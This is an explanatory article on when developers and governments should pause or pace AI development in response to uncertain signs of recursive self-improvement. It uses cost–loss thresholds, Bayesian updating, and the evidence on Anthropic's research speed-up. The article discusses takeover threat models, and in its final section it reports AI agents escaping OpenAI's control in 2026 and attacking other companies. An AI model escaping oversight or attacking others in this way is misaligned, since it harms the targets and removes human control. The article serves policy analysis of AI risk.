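# Acting too early or too late on signs of an AI takeoff

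## The decision and the two errors

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress accelerates sharply because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. People have argued for decades about whether a takeoff will happen. In 2026 a narrower question became practical: what should developers and governments do while the signs of a takeoff are visible but unclear? They can act too early, by taking a drastic step when no takeoff is under way (a false alarm), or too late, by failing to respond in time to a real one (a missed alarm).

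### How the loop works

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a loop in which a company hands much of its coding and experimentation to its current model, so the next model arrives sooner. That model takes over more of the work, and its successor arrives sooner still. Each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it starts helping to build another.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts the same idea into an equation. Let F be the capability of a lab's best model, K its computing power and x the share of that power it spends on capability research. Capability then grows at the rate

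dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

The exponent ε measures how much extra computing power speeds up research. At ε = 1/2, four times the computing power doubles the speed. The term φ(F) is the research productivity of a model with capability F, and the feedback loop comes entirely from this term. If φ stays flat as F rises, only more computing power can speed up research. If φ rises steeply, each gain in capability makes the next one come sooner. In Gan's scenario, research with the same computing power is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start. That scenario is based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not on measured parameters.

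### The steps available

A pause is a temporary halt to work that makes frontier AI models, the most advanced ones, more capable. Pacing slows or caps the gains without halting them. A developer can do either alone. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, announced two modest examples. The company would wait at least six weeks before training its next model, and 14 days before using any new frontier model to build a better one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes both measures with some scorn.

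A government can bind every developer on its territory. Amodei wants the US Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Gan lists stronger options from the AI Futures Project, including a nine-month lag on the models that labs may use for AI research and a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. Several governments could go further by treaty. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project prefers an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

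### What each error costs

| | A takeoff is under way | No takeoff is under way |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** (pause or strict pacing) | People gain time for safety work and for decisions, at the full price of the pause | False alarm: forgone benefits, lost lead, compute overhang, spent credibility |
| **Continue** | Missed alarm: irreversible harm, lost leverage | Benefits arrive on schedule |

A pause prompted by a false alarm delays whatever benefits the better models would have brought their users. It also shortens the front-runner's lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach its present capability. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates this lead at about a year. The pause also creates a compute overhang, in which computing power accumulates unused and allows faster progress when the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year and research speed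 rises with its square root, so a lab that paused for a year and then resumed its previous practices would do research twice as fast.

Lost credibility is harder to measure. Tech Trenches called Amodei's six-week delay a song familiar since 2019 and pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic could confirm that the delay had happened. A later warning with better evidence would have to overcome the same skepticism.

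The harm from acting too late, as Gan models it, is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It would fall on everyone, including people who had no part in the decision. People may lose their leverage, the practical ability to slow or stop AI development, even earlier. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, among others, warned in a September white paper that "the window for action may close" once an intelligence explosion begins. In one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes weeks, but they also call such an explosion far from certain.

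The table simplifies the choice. A pause that starts after people have lost the means to enforce it belongs in the missed-alarm cell, even though somebody acted. A pause that works also removes some of the evidence that it was needed. If the acceleration stops, onlookers cannot easily tell whether a takeoff would have followed, and they may remember a correct decision as a false alarm. Which row looks better to a person depends on whether their credence that a takeoff is under way (the probability they assign to it) exceeds the threshold above which acting has the better expected outcome.

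### How danger adds up over time

Continuing exposes people to danger every month. The usual measure of this danger is the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, so the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

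The effect of a slowdown on that number depends on where the hazard comes from. State risk builds up with time spent at a capability level, because the longer people use a model, the more chances it has to do harm. Step risk comes with each advance to a higher level, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model, and it is the same whether the advance takes a month or a year. If the 0.01 a month is all state risk, spreading the year's advances over two years raises the cumulative hazard to 0.24 and the probability to about 21 percent. If the hazard is all step risk, the cumulative hazard stays at 0.12 and the probability doesn't change.

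A pause stops step risk while it lasts, but state risk continues, so the extra months lower total risk only if people use them to make later models safer. The AI Futures Project's worked example, which Gan adopts, has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over a full-speed takeoff, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. A year's pause with a state risk of 0.01 a month adds 0.12 to that hazard. To break even, safety work during the year would have to cut the later hazard by roughly 9 percent, which seems a modest requirement if the 75 percent is anywhere near right. Without a takeoff there is much less later hazard to cut, so the required percentage is higher.

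### The signs at the end of 2026

Most of the public numbers concern one company, Anthropic, which says that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The figure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, at which the system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude did not reach AL5 in any of the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. A more basic limit is that the index tracks AI's share of the work, which can rise a great deal without research going much faster.

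The fullest outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the underlying figures. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, growth since October 2025 has run at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks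 than other companies' are.

METR named further weaknesses, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The baseline years may also have been unusually slow.

Other indicators are more dramatic but less informative. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that coding is only part of the job, so this cannot mean eight times as much research. He still infers that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree. Staff with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these polls very little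 weight because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the company's. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The gap between the twelvefold and twofold estimates suggests that much of the speed-up individuals perceive does not lead to better models arriving sooner.

It is less clear how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique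 like this can raise the pace of progress once without AI speeding up its own development, which could explain at least some of the acceleration.

That 80 percent matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. Four-fifths of a doubling is a speed-up of about 1.7 or 1.8 from AI alone, close enough to 2 that small choices of method decide whether the threshold is met. Anthropic's own assessments have varied accordingly. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version of the same report, the company considered a factor above 2 plausible. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi). *Derived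 from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two filings made a day apart in November. On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November it told investors that the company had met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

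Even a doubling due entirely to AI would not settle whether a takeoff has begun. Rodriguez describes the plot of Anthropic's scores as a line that becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. A one-time improvement in tools would produce a line that steepens once and then stays straight, but the first year of a loop could look the same. In Gan's terms, the open question is whether φ will keep rising with each new model, and a single year of data is weak evidence on that. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would block further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it has no confidence in the conclusion. The September white paper lists several things that could still stop the loop, including limits on computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

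Outsiders cannot do much to resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement that appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He also wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it’s hard to say exactly how much". Tests of public models are not making up for the missing evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

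People have changed their forecasts by very different amounts in response to the same evidence. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had expected a superhuman AI researcher around 2030, but after METR's report his median was 2027. Thezvi, who is himself worried about AI takeoff, thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He points out that small differences in acceleration lead to large differences in dates.

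### Four positions

Some people would stop before the signs are clear. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, wants a pause until safety and security are in a much better state, because he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Others would move fast now and pause just before deployment. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model in which, as Gan summarises it, a later pause can be worth more. A third group would wait for firm evidence, and can cite sceptics of recursive self-improvement such as Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. A fourth group would limit the pace of progress and fix in advance the triggers for stronger measures. Amodei's calls for pacing and the AI Futures Project's proposed risk ceiling both belong here.

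## How likely a takeoff must be before a pause is worth its cost

Meteorologists have a simple rule for deciding when an uncertain danger justifies a precaution. Suppose a town can grit its roads at a cost C, and will suffer a loss L if ice forms on roads it left alone. Let p be the probability of ice. Gritting costs C whatever the weather does, while doing nothing costs pL on average. The town should therefore grit whenever pL is greater than C, or in other words whenever

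p > C/L

The fraction C/L is the cost–loss ratio. *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to Ångström in 1922. J. C. Thompson brought it into the study of weather forecasts in 1952, and in 1977 Allan Murphy used it to compare the value of probability forecasts with that of yes-or-no forecasts.

When protection costs little compared with the loss it prevents, the rule justifies many false alarms. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* applies it to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, so the ratio of cost to loss is 60/600, or 0.1. The boy should shout once the probability of a wolf reaches 10 percent, even though as many as 90 percent of his shouts might then be false. A false alarm is therefore weak evidence of a bad decision.

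Doctors need a more general rule, because a treatment can harm healthy patients and may not cure sick ones. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic version, by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. If B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H).

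The same reasoning gives a threshold credence for a pause. Let F be the net cost of acting when there is no takeoff, and M the net gain from acting when there is one. For a person with credence p, acting gains pM on average and loses (1 − p)F. It has the better expected outcome when the gain is larger, which happens when

p > F/(F + M)

This is the medical formula with different letters. The weather rule is the special case in which protection works perfectly, so F = C and M = L − C.

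In this formula, p is the probability of a takeoff, but many published estimates give the probability of a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists several, including 20 percent from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25 percent from Amodei. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors against counting an outcome in both the probability of disease and the benefit of treatment. Someone who used Bengio's 20 percent as p, with an M that already allows for the chance that a takeoff ends well, would likewise count that chance twice and understate the case for pausing.

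### A worked example

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff "for the sake of example". In the same example, a ceiling on each company's risk cuts that chance to about 40 percent. Gan makes his own modelling assumption that the ceiling is equivalent to a 12-month pause. The two percentages are useful for seeing how the formula behaves, but they are not measurements.

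Suppose the delay in benefits from a pause is as bad as a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, whether or not a takeoff is under way. Suppose also that a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 35 percentage points during a takeoff, and that there is no risk of catastrophe without one. A pause then gains a net 34 points if there is a takeoff and loses 1 point if there isn't, so it is worthwhile when the probability of a takeoff is above 1/(1 + 34), or about 3 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and other assumptions change the threshold a good deal.

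| Assumptions | F | M | Threshold credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause costs 1 point and removes 35 points of risk | 1 | 34 | 3% |
| As above, plus 5 points of lasting harm from a false alarm | 6 | 34 | 15% |
| Same costs, but the pause removes only 10 points of risk | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| Same costs, but the pause raises risk | 6 | below 0 | none |

A pause could raise risk, for example if a careful developer stopped and a reckless one took the lead. In that case, no probability of a takeoff would be high enough to justify the pause, and a higher probability would make it a worse idea. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours being able to restrain AI, but accepts that further evidence could turn the overall case against the options actually available.

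The 5 points of lasting harm stand for losses such as a lost lead or a public that ignores the next warning. Roulston and Smith model the second, assuming that people comply more readily when forecasters reserve warnings for high probabilities. In their simplest version, the compliance rate equals the warning threshold and all forecast probabilities are equally common. The best threshold is then about 58 percent, even when protection costs almost nothing. Raising the threshold helps much less when events are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms. It then cuts average costs by less than 5 percent, because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which hardly ever come. This matters more to a government that needs the public's cooperation than to a company that can stop its own training runs.

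How much risk a pause would remove is even more uncertain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a 24-month pause that all parties observe, and finds that it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80 percent to 6.7 percent. With the 6-point false-alarm cost, that lowers the threshold to 8 percent. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger, including a 25 percent chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, from the group Samotsvety Forecasting, and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. Those estimates don't assume a takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable with the 75 percent. But if a takeoff carried only a 10 percent risk, and the pause cut the cumulative hazard by the same proportion as in Gan's scenario, the pause would remove about 6 points and the threshold would be 54 percent.

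Two people can agree on how likely a takeoff is and on the downsides of a pause, but still disagree about whether to pause because they expect a pause to achieve different things.

### What a sign does to the credence

We can use Bayes' rule to update the estimated probability that a takeoff is under way when a new sign appears. This requires three numbers: the estimated probability before the sign appeared (the prior), the probability of seeing the sign if a takeoff is under way (the hit rate), and the probability of seeing it if none is (the false-alarm rate).

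With a prior of 10 percent, a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent, 100 out of 1,000 situations like this one involve a takeoff, and 80 of those produce the sign. Of the 900 without a takeoff, 270 also produce it. The sign therefore appears in 350 situations, 80 of which involve a takeoff, so the new credence after seeing it (the posterior) is 80/350, or 23 percent. This is above the 15 percent threshold in the table but well below 40 percent.

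A second sign of the same quality would raise the credence to 44 percent if it were independent of the first. Independent signs are hard to find here. METR's twofold estimate relies partly on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, so treating the two as separate signs would count some of the same evidence twice.

How much a sign should raise the credence in a takeoff depends on the ratio of its hit rate to its false-alarm rate. A sign with a hit rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 80 percent would raise the 10 percent credence only to 12 percent. The eightfold growth in code merged at Anthropic may be a similarly weak sign. We would expect similar growth in a takeoff, but good coding tools could produce it without one.

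Nobody has measured these rates for AI, and there are no past takeoffs to estimate them from, so they are judgments. Much of the disagreement about the evidence is really about the false-alarm rate. Someone who thinks that reasoning models alone could easily have produced the recent acceleration might double the false-alarm rate in the first example to 60 percent. The posterior then falls from 23 percent to 13 percent, which is below the 15 percent threshold. Some decision rules, such as minimax regret, try to do without agreed probabilities.

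### Acting now or after the next sign

The formula compares a pause now with no pause at all. In practice, people can also wait for one more sign and pause if it appears. Doctors have the same option when they can order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease in that case. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test first in between.

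If the threshold for a pause is 15 percent and the next sign has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent, someone with a credence below about 6 percent would stay under the threshold even if the sign appeared. Someone above about 38 percent would stay over it even if the sign didn't appear. Neither has a reason to wait for the sign, because it can't change their decision. Between 6 and 38 percent, waiting is the best choice as long as it has no downside.

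But if a takeoff is under way, waiting loses some of the benefit of a pause. If the delay loses 5 of the 34 points that a prompt pause would have gained, the range of credences in which waiting is best shrinks to between 7 and 28 percent. A person with a credence of 30 percent, who should wait if the delay loses nothing, should then pause immediately. If people would have no leverage left by the time the sign arrived, the range disappears, and the single threshold of 15 percent applies again. The option value of waiting depends on how fast the evidence arrives compared with how fast the chance to use it runs out.

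### Milder steps

Other steps besides a full pause are possible, and each has its own F and M and therefore its own threshold. For example, a form of pacing that loses half a point, leaves no lasting harm after a false alarm, and removes 10 points of risk in a takeoff would be worth adopting at a credence of 5 percent.

The option of pacing also raises the threshold for a pause, because a pause now has to beat pacing as well as inaction. Compared with pacing, a pause gains 34 − 9.5 = 24.5 more points in a takeoff and loses 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 more points without one. The threshold therefore rises from 15 percent to 5.5/(5.5 + 24.5), or about 18 percent. A person whose credence climbed steadily would start pacing at 5 percent and move to a pause at about 18 percent.

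Some steps, by design, do little harm if the alarm is false. One example is the nine-month lag on models used for AI research, an option from the AI Futures Project. The rule slows companies considerably if AI is speeding up research a great deal, but they lose little by using older models if it isn't. The AI Futures Project thinks sceptics might accept the rule because, on their own view, it would hardly affect anything. F in the formula is therefore small, so a low credence in a takeoff is enough to justify the rule.

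The think tank IFP proposes moving resources away from particular kinds of automated research once a danger threshold is passed, with the thresholds "set based on careful analysis". These thresholds apply to activities, so to set them well, somebody would still have to judge how strongly each activity indicates danger and how much would be lost by stopping it.

### Thresholds that people have published for AI

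Few people have published anything like a threshold for how likely a takeoff must be to justify a pause. Gan comes close, but he reports catastrophe risk and the cost to customers without converting one into the other. Most other attempts concern a related quantity, the greatest risk of extinction that a society should accept in return for the benefits of AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this the "Faust parameter", according to *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*.

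In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how long people should keep using an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. His rule is to continue as long as the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction is greater than the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. He puts that value at about 6 for the average American today. With an annual risk of 1 percent, the ratio is 10 and people should continue for a while, but with a risk of 2 percent, it is 5 and they should stop at once.

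How long people should run the AI depends on how much they value getting richer once they are already rich. With logarithmic utility, a standard assumption under which doubling anyone's consumption is equally valuable at any income, Jones finds that they should run it for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If people are more risk averse, extra wealth loses its value faster, and they should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If they are still more risk averse, the total risk they should accept falls to 2 percent. Jones calls his annual risks completely made up. He also finds that people might reasonably accept much larger risks if AI made them live longer, because longer lives lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does.

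Growiec and Prettner (2025) are more cautious in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compare a future in which AI takes over the economy with one in which people give up such AI and growth continues at 1.75 percent a year. In one of their results, society should go ahead only if the probability of doom is below 0.28 percent. If a takeoff carried a 75 percent risk of doom and there were no risk otherwise, this threshold would correspond to a credence in a takeoff of about 0.4 percent. However, giving up the technology, as in their alternative, costs far more than delaying it for a year and also removes more of the risk.

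*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, calculates how bad losing control would have to be, compared with the benefit of winning safely, before a state would rather pause. It fixes the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent. The threshold depends on how far ahead the state is, how much winning matters and what its rival does.

A commenter in *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing* would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model. Most of the gap between that figure and Jones's one in three comes from assumptions about values and risks that no new measurement of AI progress would settle.

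### Whose costs count

Setting a single threshold also means assuming that one decision-maker weighs everyone's gains and losses. But losses from a pause are spread less evenly than losses from a catastrophe. Under the safest policy Gan highlights, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including all of the value from the first two years. Jones expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders and company heads with an unusually high tolerance for risk will decide for everybody.

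Rival states may reach opposite conclusions from the same estimate of the danger. In one outcome that Roussel and colleagues describe, the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake. The leader's pause then removes less risk than if both had stopped, so a takeoff must be more likely to justify the leader's pause.

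Whether to count people not yet born makes the largest difference. *Guys I might be an e/acc* estimates that a pause would cut the risk of human extinction from 10 percent to 5 percent, but would still cause 200 million more expected deaths among people alive now, because more of them would die before advanced AI arrived. If only those people count, M is negative and the pause isn't justified, however likely a takeoff is. If all future generations count, reducing extinction risk by 5 percentage points is worth almost any delay. Bostrom's simplest model, which counts only existing people, can favour building superintelligence even at a 97 percent risk of catastrophe.

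### Tiny probabilities of huge losses

Once future generations count in full, the formula can give absurdly low thresholds. Suppose people decide that a catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than they had thought. The harm from delaying AI's benefits, which used to be as bad as a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, is now only as bad as a 0.001 percent chance. In the first row of the table, the threshold drops from 3 percent to 0.003 percent. Growiec and Prettner show that if people don't discount the future at all, an endless human future has infinite value, and no finite gain can make up for losing it.

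*Pausing AI is positive expected value* similarly concludes that no reasonable choice of numbers would count against a pause, because the potential value of a good AI future far outweighs the other figures in the calculation. Such a conclusion doesn't depend on the evidence, so it is of little help in deciding when to act.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but however small the probability you assign to his promise, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Most people think this reasoning goes wrong somewhere, but they disagree about where.

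One possible reply is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, but whether a risk falls below it depends on the period over which the risk is measured. A hazard of 1 in 10,000 a month is below a cutoff of 1 in 1,000, but over ten years it adds up to more than 1 percent. Another reply is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. This stops the mugger, but it doesn't necessarily favour going ahead with AI, because the limit applies to the benefits as well. That is largely why Growiec and Prettner, who prefer such a limit, are so cautious.

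A simpler reply is that the probabilities under discussion aren't tiny. Someone who thinks a takeoff is 20 percent likely can justify a pause at the 15 percent threshold without appealing to astronomical stakes. This argument rightly gives no reason to pause to someone who puts the chance at one in a million.

The reply that best repairs the formula is that enormous stakes can appear on both sides. A false alarm might make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by handing the lead to a less careful developer or by discrediting a later, correct warning. The commenter who accepted a 1 in 10,000 risk adds that AI could help reduce other threats to humanity's survival, and a pause would delay that help. If the 5 points of lasting harm in the table are of this kind, they don't shrink when the catastrophe gets worse. Only the loss from the delay falls to almost nothing, so F falls from 6 to 5,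 M rises from 34 to 35, and the threshold settles at 12.5 percent, even if the catastrophe becomes another thousand times worse.

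## The case for stopping before the signs are clear

People who want to halt AI development now usually think the danger is already far above any sensible threshold. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares says a weaker view has become mainstream among AI researchers, namely that rushing to build superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people, carries at least a 10 percent chance of extinction.

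The case for halting AI development before the signs of a takeoff are clear rests on the possibility that a clear sign may come when little time is left to respond. Nobody knows how much time they will have, so people should plan for a short period. Developers won't stop on their own, because stopping would certainly cost them money and continuing might do no harm. People can lift a halt that came too early, but they can't undo an AI takeover.

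### What they would halt

The proposals differ in scope. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It wants individual countries to begin the pause at once and a treaty to follow.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Developers had already passed the upper limit when MIRI proposed it, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, but the halt might last for decades.

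Andrea Miotti, who runs the nonprofit ControlAI, would ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* describes two September 2026 bills with the same aim, one from the British MP Alex Sobel and one from US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as a system that could disempower state authorities. Regulators might find it hard to recognise such a system before it exists. MIRI's limit on computing power avoids that problem, but it also covers some harmless models.

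Miotti also rejects pacing, arguing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That is true only if all the danger is step risk and nobody uses the extra time for safety research.

### Why a clear sign may come too late

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities, so limits should be conservative. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given capability about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. An advance like that could leave very little time between the first sign and the danger.

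They also want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once one exists, a government has to control both training and how people run the model, which requires much more intrusive inspections than controlling training alone.

Outsiders may learn of a sign long after it appears. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the first anniversary of the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that AI agents began to escape from OpenAI's control in May 2026 and were attacking other companies by July. They say OpenAI did not give even a partial explanation until the end of July, and the public learned in August that the events had been much worse. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) concludes that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning. But the episode can also support waiting,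 since the public found out before anyone had lost control for good.

### The arithmetic of reaction time

If people need six months to respond to a sign, how far AI advances in that time depends on how fast it is improving. A common measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time at about seven months over 2019–2025, but at 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) both give about four months, though the institute's figure is for a stricter version of the measure that requires an 80 percent success rate.

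If the time horizon doubles every d months, then over r months it grows by a factor of 2^(r/d).

| Time needed to respond | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 64-fold | about 300-fold |

People who need six months therefore have to start well before AI reaches a dangerous level. If a time horizon of 100 hours were dangerous, they would have to start when the horizon reached 35 hours if it doubled every four months, or 24 hours if it doubled every 89 days.

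These figures assume a constant doubling time, but in a takeoff it would shrink. If one doubling took four months and each later one took half as long as the one before, the horizon would quadruple in six months and then double twice more in the next six weeks.

However, the time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, not how dangerous the model is. A model with four times the horizon isn't necessarily four times as dangerous, and nobody knows what horizon would be dangerous.

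The six months are also an assumption, and governments can sometimes act much faster. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* recounts that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to disable both for everyone. Zvi says in *AI #175* that this set a precedent for ordering models offline on 90 minutes' notice. But the order applied to the use of finished models, not the training of new ones, and the interruption lasted only a few weeks.

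International agreements take far longer. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear arms treaty in 1991, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. If the doubling time is four months, nine years contains 27 doublings. A treaty that took that long would come too late unless negotiations began many years before the sign appeared.

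One remedy is to prepare the response in advance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI report, proposes an "Off Switch", the technical and legal capacity to shut down AI systems in an emergency and keep frontier development halted for a long time. People who disagree about the danger could build it together without agreeing to use it. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* similarly argues that campaigners have to be organised before an opportunity for political change appears. The argument for preparing early is the most persuasive part of the case, because it applies even if a halt today would be premature. A country that had cut its response time from two years to one month could wait for much better evidence before acting.

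### Planning for the shortest deadline

PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* uses a rule it credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Under this rule, people facing an uncertain deadline should do whatever would be best if it came as early as possible. For example, a student who knows only that an exam is sometime this week should revise tonight. If the exam turns out to be on Friday, she has lost little by starting early.

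Suppose AI is equally likely to reach a dangerous level at any time in the next 24 months, and a response takes six months. People who start today still have a 25 percent chance of being too late. Every month they wait adds about 4 percentage points.

Taken literally, though, the rule would have justified a halt ten years ago, because the deadline could always be tomorrow, however unlikely that is. PauseAI doesn't rely on the rule alone. The group accepts that people have to weigh the risks against the downsides of pausing, and argues that the chance of a catastrophe soon is already large enough to justify a pause. Short deadlines strengthen this argument because they make waiting more dangerous.

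### Why developers might not stop themselves

Advocates of an early halt doubt that developers would stop at the right moment on their own, so they want governments to act early. A company that stops is certain to lose revenue, but it may not prevent any harm, because the danger may not be real or a rival may cause the catastrophe anyway. Suppose a company thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if it continues and 9 percent if it stops and its rivals carry on. By stopping, it would give up its profits to reduce the risk by 1 percentage point. That reduction might be worth far more to humanity than the lost profits, but the company alone would bear the loss.

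Stopping is also getting harder. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*, so its shareholders now stand to lose from a halt as well. PauseAI expects the industry to spend more on lobbying against a pause the longer people wait.

Some advocates conclude that halting at human-level AI would be harder than halting today, because the reward for continuing would be enormous by then and a few people with a capable model might be able to carry on the research in secret. But they acknowledge that AI is already unpopular, and that large job losses could create far more political support for a halt than exists now.

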